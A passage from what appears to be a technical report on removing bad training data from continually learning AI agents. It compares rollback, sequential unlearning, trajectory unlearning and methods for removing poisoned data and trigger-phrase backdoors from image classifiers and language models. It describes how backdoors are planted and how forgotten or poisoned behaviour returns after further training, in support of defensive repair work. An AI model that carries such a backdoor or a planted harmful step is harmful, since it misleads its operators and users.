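An operator could instead unlearn first and then fine-tune on good data. According to *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), fine-tuning on the whole retain set can make a linear model match a retrained one on the records in that set, but not necessarily on similar inputs outside it. For an agent, those inputs would include new tasks that resemble the ones in the bad trajectories, where the operator most wants to repair its behavior. Using the whole retain set also gives up most of the compute saved by not retraining.

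#### Keeping a summary of each stage

The theorem doesn't apply to a method that knows what happened at each stage either. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study models that learn one task after another with a penalty on movement like the theorem's. After each task $i$, their system stores the change in the weights and an estimate $H_i$ of the curvature of that task's loss. To remove a task, it takes the stored change, multiplies it by

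$$(H_i+\lambda I)^{-1}\lambda$$

for every retained task that came later, and subtracts the result from the current weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each factor estimates how much of the old change survived that later task.

In the toy model, the factor is one half. When the agent learned the bad record first, that record moved the weight by +4 and the good record that followed halved this effect, so the operator subtracts 2 and takes the weight from 3 to 1. When the agent learned the bad record last, that record moved the weight by +3.5 and nothing followed, so the operator subtracts 3.5 and takes the weight from 4.5 to 1. Gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps could not bring both agents to this clean weight.

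Hu, Duan and Zhang tested the method on an image classifier that learned 30 tasks. They trained only its last three layers. The error in the table is the distance from the retrained weights after the system removed several tasks.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak GPU memory (MB) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Detailed curvature estimate | 269 | 5,679 | 0.0087 |
| One curvature value per weight | 284 | 1,130 | 0.0094 |
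| No correction | 261 | 974 | 0.0835 |

The simpler curvature estimate was almost as accurate as the detailed one and used a fifth of the memory. With no correction, the old task's influence fades only as the model trains on later tasks, which works worst for recent tasks. With or without a correction, the system can add noise before release to get the same kind of guarantee as Rewind-to-Delete, but the uncorrected model needs much more noise, which reduces its accuracy more.

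Storage would be manageable for an agent with an adapter. If the adapter had 40 million weights and each update stored two 2-byte values per weight, each update would add 160 MB, and a year of updates every five hours would add about 280 GB. But the guarantee assumes that each stage minimizes its loss plus the penalty, which a short round of fine-tuning with Adam doesn't do. The trained part of the classifier also had only about 420,000 weights, compared with the adapter's 40 million. Like replay, the correction doesn't remove any contamination from the agent's later trajectories.

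### When the bad data is recent

The data that local methods removed most slowly in the Princeton experiments also takes the least compute to remove by rollback. When the refusals were trained last, a checkpoint saved just before that stage would have been the clean reference model, as in the RESTOR test. The optimizer state would have caused no trouble, because the researchers reset it before each stage.

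An operator who lacks the right checkpoint, or whose refusals come from an earlier stage, would have to repeat the stages that followed. The table counts every time the model trains on an example, including repeats.

| Position of the refusals | Examples to train on again after rollback |
|---|---|
| First | 72,000 |
| Second | 32,000 |
| Third | 16,000 |
| Last | 0 |

One unlearning pass over the refusals takes 4,500 examples in every case. Local unlearning therefore saves the most compute on old data, which the models also tended to forget faster. On the newest data, it saves no compute compared with rollback and usually works more slowly.

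This comparison is an inference from two studies. The Princeton researchers measured how quickly models forgot, and *Unlearning at Scale* measured how much training a replay had to repeat, but neither compared local unlearning with rollback on the same model. Still, an operator who finds bad records in yesterday's updates and has a clean checkpoint from the day before has little reason to start with gradient ascent.

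## Repeated unlearning, further training and agents' trajectories

An agent that learns for months will probably need bad data removed more than once, and it resumes training after each removal. Most of the unlearning experiments in the last section removed one forget set and then stopped. When researchers unlearn repeatedly on the same model, the damage accumulates, and later training can bring back what the model had stopped producing.

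### Three hundred removals in a row

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, removed 300 records from a language model one at a time, whereas earlier tests had usually stopped before ten removals. They had GPT-4o write 600 short records containing invented personal details, invented research papers and code, and harmful texts such as rumors. They fine-tuned a model on all 600, then unlearned half of them, starting each removal from the weights left by the previous one. The clean reference was a copy of the model fine-tuned only on the other 300.

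They scored each model by how closely it matched this reference. If $F$ measures how well the model reproduces the forgotten records and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's result, the forgetting score is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right).$$

The retention score applies the same formula to the retained records. A perfect match scores 1. A model that reproduces nothing scores 0 on both, so a low forgetting score can mean that the model forgot too much or too little.

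The table shows both scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, with the forgetting score first. "NPO with KL" adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data.

| Removals | Gradient ascent | NPO | NPO with KL | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| 120 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| 180 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
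| 240 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.98 |

The last row is the most reliable because, for the earlier rows, Xu and colleagues estimated the reference results by interpolation instead of training a separate reference.

The removals also damaged abilities unrelated to the records. The next table gives the percentage of GSM8K's school mathematics problems that each model solved after 300 removals.

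| Model | Clean reference | Gradient ascent | NPO | NPO with KL | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3 | 0 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| Yi 6B | 38.4 | 0 | 0 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.8 | 0 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.4 | 0 | 0 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.8 | 0 | 57.9 | 73.1 | 74.3 |

NPO lowered one model's score by 8 points and left two others unable to solve any problem, so an operator can't infer the damage from results on a different model. NPO also damaged mathematical ability more than recall. On a general-knowledge test where guessing earns 25%, it lowered Llama 2's score from 47% to 37%. An agent's tasks usually take many steps, as mathematics does, so a quick knowledge test could miss most of the harm.

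FIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, chooses how to handle each removal request:

1. It looks for passages that closely resemble text it has already removed. If leaving such a passage out hardly changes the model's loss on the request, FIT skips it.
2. It measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the request's input. For a weak response it trains the model on random labels, for a medium one it uses NPO, and for a strong one it uses the more cautious NPO with KL.
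3. It switches off each layer in turn to see which ones matter most for the request, and updates only the top quarter.

Choosing the algorithm mattered most. Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score fell to 14.1 without that step, compared with 55.7 without the filter and 55.0 without the choice of layers. The filter could matter more for an agent, because one broken tool can produce hundreds of nearly identical bad trajectories.

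FIT kept three of the five models within two points of the reference in mathematics. The other two, which had been the best at mathematics, lost about 11 points each. Unlike a continually fine-tuned agent, the models learned nothing new between removals.

### Why each removal makes the next one worse

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of the growing damage. First, each removal does some harm to the rest of the model, and this harm accumulates. Second, removing one set of records also weakens the model's memory of similar records. If the operator later removes those at the usual strength, the method overshoots because the model has already partly forgotten them.

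They demonstrated the second effect by having a model forget invented authors from TOFU in five groups of four, one after another, using NPO together with training on retained data. Before they reached a later group, the model already gave that group's answers a much lower probability than at the start. They also removed each group from a fresh copy of the model, and these copies lost less general ability for about the same amount of forgetting.

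The toy model with one weight behaves similarly under gradient ascent. Suppose the weight is 5, the operator removes two bad records, each with the value 8, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first removal moves the weight by 1.5, to 3.5. The second starts further from 8, where the gradient is larger, and moves the weight by 2.25. Removing both records in one step would have moved the weight by 3 in total instead of 3.75.

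Wuerkaixi and colleagues' remedy, ALKN, builds on the task vector method. It modifies the fine-tuning on the forget set that precedes the subtraction in three ways:

- It gives each token a training weight of $\sigma(s(p-1))$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token beforehand, $s$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function from SimNPO's loss. The training weight is one half for a token the model was sure of and smaller for one it had partly forgotten.
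- It selects which of the model's weights to change, favoring those that matter for the removal, do little harm to retained knowledge and played no large part in earlier removals.
- It uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier removals changed substantially.

The table shows a combined score for the model's remaining abilities after each group. The small model Phi-1.5 started at 0.52.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
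|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| NPO with retained data | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Task vector | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With NPO, the fifth removal harmed the model's performance three times as much as the first. ALKN removed the fifth group of data about as thoroughly as NPO did, and the model kept 87% of its original score. ALKN did less well when it was used to remove three Harry Potter books in turn from Llama 2, as their contents overlap heavily. The model's score for reproducing other text fell from 0.69 to 0.46 with ALKN, and to zero with NPO.

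Repeated unlearning can also make a model harder to change. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that unlearned several random sets of images in sequence. Their accuracy on the last set, which should have been low, was on average about 33% higher than that of models that unlearned only that set.

Both problems are reasons to make fewer, larger repairs. When Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, removing a forget set all at once did little harm, while 25 removals in a row caused a rapid decline. An operator can therefore benefit from collecting bad records and removing them together, but the faulty agent then stays in use longer and produces more contaminated training data.

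### How forgotten material comes back

A later removal can undo an earlier one. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) studies this in image classifiers, not language models. The models went through three rounds of unlearning, each with different images to forget. The paper calls the return of forgotten images "forgetting reversal" and the gradual loss of accuracy on retained images "knowledge erosion".

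A face classifier that had unlearned a first group of people through gradient ascent still recognized 36% of their test photos. After it unlearned a second group, that share rose to 92%. With SalUn, a method that assigns random labels and changes only selected weights, the share rose from under 1% to 38%. Another method, Boundary Shrink, caused severe knowledge erosion, and accuracy on the retained people fell from 85% to 41% between the first and third rounds. Park and colleagues attribute the renewed recognition of forgotten people to later updates that shift the boundaries between classes and put forgotten images back on the correct side.

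Their own method, SAFER, keeps the model's internal representations of each retained class close together. It also trains the model to score the original label of a forgotten image below at least one other label. On the face photos, recognition accuracy stayed at zero for forgotten people and around 95% for the others. SAFER worked less well when the classifier estimated people's ages and had to forget individuals whose photos shared labels with retained ones. Accuracy on the forgotten photos rose from 72% to 79% over the three rounds, while a retrained model scored 67% at the end. An agent's bad trajectories resemble this harder case, because they belong to the same kinds of tasks as the good ones.

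#### Harmless training can revive it

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes experiments in which language models recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not include it. A model retrained without the forget set should not recover that content, because it never learned it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Gradient ascent and NPO can make an unwanted answer less likely without removing the underlying knowledge, so later training can make the answer likely again. The theory covers knowledge that models acquire through fine-tuning, as these agents do.

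A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the strength of a bad answer is $g \times k$, where $k = 4$ stores the false fact and $g = 1$ is a weight that the model uses for every answer of the same form. If unlearning lowers $g$ to 0, the bad answer disappears. If training on correct answers of the same form then raises $g$ to 1, the bad answer returns at full strength because $k$ never changed. In the clean reference model, $k$ is 0, so raising $g$ does not produce the bad answer.

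*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies similar sentence structure as the main cause of the effect. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that the paper's defense is to paraphrase the forget set. The role of sentence structure is worrying for agents, because their trajectories all use the same format of commands and results. Training on new, sound trajectories might be especially likely to revive forgotten ones, but none of these studies tested that.

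*When Forgotten Facts Return* also argues that a fair test should give the retrained model the same further training. In its experiments, which used models that represent a database of linked facts as numbers, even the retrained model recovered some of the removed facts. Without this comparison, an operator could mistake ordinary learning for a failed repair.

The forgotten content returns more directly if the operator accidentally trains on it again, for example because a copy is still in the accumulated training set. When *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained Llama 2 on the forgotten TOFU answers, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO relearned them rapidly. Models unlearned with DareU, the method the paper proposes, relearned the answers more slowly, but still faster than a model that had never seen them.

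#### Defenses

Some newer methods hold up much better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned answers with the JensUn method gave only 3% of them after further fine-tuning on unrelated data, and also 3% after fine-tuning on the retain set, which is a harder test. With RMU, the next best method, the figure was 23%. JensUn needed 400 training steps for this, twice the default.

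*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) links the return of forgotten material to the side effects of removing it. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning, forgetting generally survived if it occurred before the loss on retained data had risen by 0.1%. The fine-tuning could usually reverse later forgetting. An operator could therefore stop unlearning at that threshold, using only a sample of good data to detect it.

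Xu and colleagues also tested FIT under further training. After they fine-tuned the unlearned Llama 3 8B on a mixture of retained and unrelated data, FIT had the highest forgetting score of all the methods. It stayed competitive when they used either kind of data alone.

Forgotten content can return even without further training. Operators often compress a model by rounding its weights to four bits. If unlearning has changed a weight only slightly, rounding can cancel the change. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an original weight of 2.30 and an unlearned weight of 2.41 both become 2.29. Operators should therefore test the compressed version that users will get.

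Xu and colleagues, in a survey of unlearning published later the same year, treat persistence through later updates as a separate kind of evidence and conclude that tests of the model alone do not establish it. An agent can also retrieve forgotten material from outside its weights. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to each of two language models and gave the resulting agents a persistent memory. In five of the six cases, the memory raised their scores on the questions they were supposed to have forgotten. If such answers enter the next training batch, the agent will learn them again.

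*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools such as search. It proposes unlearning the knowledge, then using reinforcement learning to penalize the agent for looking it up again. That penalty makes sense for secret information, but an agent that has learned a false fact should look up the true one.

### Forgetting a course of action

Most of these experiments removed facts, texts or image labels. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, instead tried to remove whole sequences of actions. In their example, a household agent learned from a poisoned trajectory for putting an alarm clock on a desk. The trajectory completes the task but includes an unnecessary step, running the microwave. Because the agent succeeded, training rewarded that step along with the rest. The agent might later run the microwave in similar situations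 during other tasks.

The operator can't make the agent forget how to run a microwave, because it needs to do that to heat food. Shi and Wang therefore define the goal as an agent that no longer reproduces the given trajectory but still completes that task, and all others, as often as before.

Methods such as NPO were designed for text and treat a trajectory as a separate prompt-response pair for each step. They lower the probability of every action in the trajectory, including those the task requires, such as picking up an alarm clock, so the agent avoids the bad trajectory but can no longer do the task.

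#### How GiRPO works

GiRPO extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent attempts the same task several times and training favors the attempts that earned more than the group's average. For a task with a trajectory to forget, it works as follows:

1. The agent makes several new attempts, and each earns its normal reward.
2. GiRPO adds the forget trajectory to the group as if the agent had just produced it, with a reward $r^f$ slightly below the worst of the real attempts.
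3. It calculates the mean reward $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the real attempts alone.
4. It scores each real attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the mean. The forget trajectory gets the score

$$A^f = \max\left(\frac{r^f-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\,-\lambda\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\lambda$ limits the penalty.

5. Training makes the actions in each trajectory more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each action's probability depends on everything that happened before it in the task.

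Suppose four real attempts all succeed, each earning a reward of 10, and the forget trajectory gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would include all five in the average, giving each success a score of +0.5 and the forget trajectory −2. It would reinforce the four successes even though they were equally good. GiRPO gives the successes 0 and, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the forget trajectory −0.1. Without the limit, the penalty would be very large, because the real attempts have a standard deviation of zero.

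On tasks with nothing to forget, GiRPO also penalizes the agent for moving away from its original behavior.

#### Results on household tasks and shopping

Shi and Wang tested GiRPO in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The agents were Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights, already trained with reinforcement learning to do these tasks well. In one ALFWorld test, the agent had to forget a trajectory for each of the 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, the forget set covered 100 of 1,000 tasks.

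In the table, "repeated exactly" is the share of new attempts with the same sequence of actions as the forget trajectory. "Similarity" is GPT-4o-mini's rating of how alike the two strategies are. All figures are percentages.

| Test and method | Solved, tasks with forget trajectories | Repeated exactly | Similarity | Solved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, before unlearning | 91.5 | 33.9 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
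| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 85.6 |
| NPO with GRPO | 82.5 | 12.2 | 67.4 | 89.0 |
| GiRPO | 88.4 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 88.5 |
| WebShop, before unlearning | 68.1 | 19.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 54.5 | 6.2 | 83.1 | 48.8 |
| NPO | 58.7 | 16.9 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| GiRPO | 76.2 | 3.9 | 79.5 | 66.6 |

GiRPO nearly eliminated exact repeats in ALFWorld, and success on the affected tasks fell by only three points. In WebShop, the agent even became better at shopping, presumably because GiRPO also trains it on its own new attempts.

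Part of NPO's failure in ALFWorld came from its retained data, which included none of the cleaning tasks. When Shi and Wang replaced this data with alternative trajectories for the cleaning tasks, NPO's success rate on them rose from 1.2% to 87.9%. But 12% of attempts still repeated the forget trajectory, and success on tasks that involved cooling an object was 20 points lower than before unlearning. An operator who has to use NPO should include correct examples of the affected tasks in the retained data.

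The results were less clear when the forget set covered 100 ALFWorld tasks of all types, as a set of scattered bad records might. GiRPO lowered exact repeats from 19.0% to 6.7%, while NPO lowered them to 3.8% but lost 11 points on the other tasks. GiRPO lowered the similarity rating only from 75% to 70%.

Checking whether an agent exactly repeats a trajectory is also a weak test of a repair. In one example from Shi and Wang, the trajectories before and after unlearning differ only by a detour to an empty drawer, and this counts as forgetting. An agent that made such a detour and still ran the microwave would pass the test. The forget trajectories in the experiments seem to have been the agent's own ordinary attempts, and 595 of the 650 in the cleaning test completed the task. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to avoid a particular route, but they don't measure whether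 it stops taking a planted harmful step.

Shi and Wang also tried telling the agent in its prompt which trajectories to avoid. With 50 trajectories in one prompt, exact repeats fell from 22.8% to 9.2% across all ALFWorld tasks, but the success rate fell from 88.1% to 76.6%. Listing only one trajectory per prompt had little effect.

GiRPO requires an environment where the agent can attempt the affected tasks several times. A coding agent like Cursor's gets one attempt per user request, so the operator would have to rebuild the affected tasks as simulations before starting the repair.

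Shi and Wang compared the unlearned agents with the original ones, not with agents retrained without the forget trajectories. They did not fine-tune the agents afterwards, leaving recovery through fine-tuning to future work. The poisoned trajectory in their example would be at particular risk of returning because it completes the task. Once GiRPO's penalty is gone, ordinary training would reward the trajectory again whenever the agent produced it, unless the operator also changed the reward to penalize the unnecessary step.

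## When only some of the poisoned data has been found

GiRPO, like the other remedies, starts from a list of bad records. In practice that list is usually incomplete, so a repair that trains on the retain set can teach the agent the same fault again.

### Retraining on the records that nobody found

Goel and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 with image classifiers. They corrupted part of the training data, then gave each unlearning method a list of 10% to 100% of the corrupted images. They picked the listed images at random, as if developers had audited a random sample of the data.

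In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor by turning a few pixels white in the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and giving all 500 the same label. The classifier learned to assign that label whenever the white pixels appeared. In the other test, they swapped the labels of half the cat images and half the dog images.

When cat and dog labels had been swapped, retraining from scratch without the known bad images worked steadily better as more of them were found, because each swapped label does a little harm of its own. Retraining made no difference against the backdoor until at least 80% of the poisoned images had been found. The number of bad images left probably matters more than the share found. Finding 80% of 500 leaves 100, and 100 poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor in a smaller version of the test.

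Bit-exact replay and shard retraining also leave out only the listed records, so any poisoned records missing from the list stay in the training data. A complete list is even harder to compile when an agent trains on its own work, because its later trajectories can carry the fault too.

One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images listed. It does no further training, so it cannot relearn the fault from the images that the list missed. For each weight $\theta_i$, it estimates the weight's importance for the listed images, $I_i^f$, and for the whole training set, $I_i$. If $I_i^f$ is more than $\alpha$ times $I_i$, SSD shrinks the weight:

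$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_i}{I_i^f},\,1\right)\theta_i.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important for the bad images as for the whole set shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The undiscovered images do little to prevent this, because they make up a tiny part of the average over the whole set.

SSD took about 2 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. It did nothing to correct the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended on a few weights with importance ratios as high as 800, whereas no weight exceeded 200 in the cat-and-dog test. SSD shrinks only a few weights, so it cannot undo an error that is spread over many.

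### Failures even with a complete list

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training compute. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

The attacks covered the main types that Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*. An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall performance. A targeted attack changes its answers to particular inputs, and a backdoor is a targeted attack that depends on a hidden trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues added their own attack, which hides random noise in the training inputs. The noise doesn't noticeably change how the model behaves but leaves a measurable trace in the model.

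The table shows how an image classifier recovered from an untargeted attack with 1,250 poisoned images.

| Treatment | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6 |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2 |
| Further training on good data | 86.7 |
| SCRUB (alternates forgetting with training on good data) | 84.2 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8 |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3 |
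| Gradient ascent | 10.0 |

The images belong to ten classes, so gradient ascent left the classifier about as accurate as random guessing. Further training on good data nearly repaired this damage, but it typically failed against targeted attacks. Gradient ascent helped against a targeted attack on the image classifier but not against a backdoor in GPT-2, a small language model trained to rate film reviews. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that removes one kind of poison will remove another.

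The noise attack gives another reason not to check a repair with a privacy test. For each poisoned record, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the noise $\xi$ with the gradient $g$ of the model's loss with respect to the clean input:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise had no influence on the model, these values average zero. After unlearning, they still revealed the poison, although most methods had done well on a standard test of whether a record was in the training data. This particular trace is harmless, but the same privacy test could also miss poison that does harm.

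Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned records moved the weights much further than the same number of ordinary records, and they moved them in directions where good records have almost no gradient. The toy model in the section on old checkpoints had a weight like this, which the bad record moved and the good records never changed. More good data can't correct such a weight, so a repair has to use the bad records themselves.

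A larger comparison, *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), also found that success depended strongly on the type of attack. It assembled 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA, and tested the removal of flipped labels and of a backdoor. In each case, 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, and the methods had the complete list of poisoned images.

### Newer methods that work from a few examples

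The 2024 results left SSD as the only tested option for an operator with a short list, but with a large loss of accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced that loss by making SSD's importance estimates less prone to extreme values, so that it damages fewer weights by mistake. *Potion* also changed the stopping rule. The method now shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the known bad images their false labels only a fifth as often as before. This test needs no clean data and no estimate of how much poison remains.

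The next table gives accuracy on images that contain the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the poison. The middle columns average over lists that cover 10% to 100% of the poisoned images. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and trigger | No repair | Retraining without the listed images | Potion | Potion with one listed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
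| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, white pixels | 18.2 | 40.7 | 93.7 | 68.0 |
| Imagenette, white pixels | 12.6 | 25.8 | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| Imagenette, pixels in a random corner | 56.3 | 65.4 | 97.7 | no effect |
| Imagenette, faint waves over the whole image | 14.3 | 26.2 | 80.8 | 23.6 |
| ImageNet, white pixels | 11.0 | 39.8 | 70.8 | 38.3 |

On the CIFAR datasets, Potion lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.4 points, while SSD lowered it by 5.7. Potion was less effective when the trigger blended into the image and on the largest dataset. Schoepf and colleagues left out the swapped-label test because mislabeled images have no common feature that a method could remove all at once. Potion might therefore suit an agent with a backdoor better than one whose task checker passed many unrelated mistakes. The mixed-up names in RESTOR were similarly diffuse, and no method repaired them.

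#### Starting from one wrong answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single wrong output and search for the training records that caused it. An influence function estimates how much each training record $z_{\text{tr}}$ contributed to the model's answer on a test input $z_{\text{te}}$:

$$\text{Infl} = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{tr}}),$$

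where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $H$ its curvature. By themselves, these scores were a poor guide to the poison. Li and colleagues therefore recalculated them after giving the test image a random label and blurring, rotating or recoloring it. The influence of poisoned records fell with almost every such change, while that of clean records showed no consistent pattern. The method flags the records whose influence keeps falling, and the operator retrains without them.

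This method cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The best of the other detection methods did so in only three. But most of the records it flagged were clean. For one backdoor on CIFAR-10, it found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must also have flagged about 3,260 clean ones. Removing clean records along with the poisoned ones cost little accuracy when the model was retrained or trained further on the remaining data, but much more when SSD or SCRUB was used.

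The experiments also show that the share of poison found can be a misleading measure of progress. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without them stopped the attack completely. When the model was instead retrained without the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time. Stopping another attack required removing nearly all the poison.

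#### A language model with 40 known examples

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, studied the same problem in language models fine-tuned through adapters, which is much closer to how many agents learn. They trained on about 8,000 instructions, 799 of which contained a trigger phrase and were paired with a science-fiction response unrelated to the request. RapidUn then received about 40 of the poisoned examples and 120 clean ones.

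One unlearning method combines gradient ascent on the bad examples with ordinary training on the good ones, and uses influence estimates to give each example its own weight. A bad example gets more weight if it strongly affects the other bad examples and has little effect on the good ones.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

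| Model | Attack success, known triggers (%) | Attack success, new triggers (%) | Perplexity on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.4 | 46.2 | 50.5 |
| Trained further on the 120 good examples only | 86.0 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| Gradient ascent with good examples | 25.3 | 13.2 | 45.3 |
| RapidUn | 15.3 | 9.6 | 44.6 |
| Retrained without any poison | 5.0 | 4.5 | 30.6 |

With only 10 known examples, RapidUn reduced attack success on known triggers to 24%. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the rate from 62.5% to 22.4%, while retraining reduced it to 3.0%. RapidUn did worse on a dataset of 57,000 instructions, where it lowered attack success by only 29 points, compared with 97 for retraining. It took about 8 minutes on that dataset, and retraining took 10 hours.

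The retrained model in these comparisons was trained without any of the 799 poisoned examples, so an operator who had found only 40 could not have produced it. Zhao and colleagues did not test retraining with the other 759 still in the data, which would have been the realistic alternative for that operator. If an agent's accumulated training set still contained those examples, its next update could plant the backdoor again.

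An operator who has found only some of the bad data now has better options than in early 2024, at least against faults with a recognizable trigger, but the general problem remains. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data has been identified. None of the experiments with Potion, Δ-Influence and RapidUn included an agent that keeps learning after the repair.

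### Finding more of the bad records

A random audit can show how incomplete a list of known bad trajectories is. Suppose an agent has trained on 20,000 trajectories, and the operator carefully inspects 2,000 of them at random and finds 8 bad ones. The whole log then probably contains about 80, so about 72 are still undiscovered. Eight found through user complaints would not support this estimate, because complaints are not a random sample.

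The operator can then look for what the eight have in common, such as a website, a user account, or a version of a tool or task checker. If all eight came from one website that supplied only 2% of the log, the operator can put everything from that website in the forget set. This removes some sound records but doesn't require finding the other 72 bad ones one by one. It works only if the operator stored the source of each trajectory when the agent produced it.

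If the records have no obvious common source, influence estimates can suggest which ones to inspect next. Li and colleagues found that the search should start from a failure of the deployed model. When they started from a known poisoned training image in CIFAR-10 instead, they found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time. Starting from several failures also made the flagged images more likely to be poisoned. In one test on Imagenette, the share that were poisoned rose from 49% with one failure to 67% with five. An operator should therefore save the inputs on which the agent failed, as well as the bad records.

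Influence estimates are less useful for dating the first bad record. In the CIFAR-10 example, the method wrongly flagged about 3,260 of 50,000 images. If false alarms occur at the same rate and are scattered randomly through an agent's log, the first one will be at about record 15 on average, even if all the poison arrived last week. Replaying from the first flagged record would then repeat almost all of the training. The operator should inspect the earliest flagged records before choosing a checkpoint.

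The earliest confirmed bad record gives a date that is probably too late. Suppose that bad records have arrived at a steady rate since the fault began, and that the earliest of the eight found in the audit is 60 days old. If the fault had begun 87 days ago, the chance that all eight would fall within the last 60 days is only

$$\left(\frac{60}{87}\right)^8 \approx 5\%.$$

The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the fault began within the last 87 days, but not within the last 60. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the earliest known record could leave nearly four weeks of bad data in the weights.

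### Testing saved versions to find the first bad one

An operator who can reproduce the fault can also find out when it first appeared by testing old versions of the agent. Suppose 100 updates have produced versions 1 to 100, the original model is clean and version 100 is faulty. If the fault persisted after it first appeared, the operator can use bisection, which tests the middle version each time and discards half of the remaining candidates. Seven tests are always enough, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 100.

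| Test | Version | Result | Possible first faulty versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | faulty | 1–50 |
| 2 | 25 | clean | 26–50 |
| 3 | 37 | faulty | 26–37 |
| 4 | 31 | clean | 32–37 |
| 5 | 34 | clean | 35–37 |
| 6 | 35 | clean | 36–37 |
| 7 | 36 | clean | 37 |

The operator can now restore version 36 and search the data from update 37 for the cause. With one update every five hours, this narrows the search from about three weeks of training data to a single batch.

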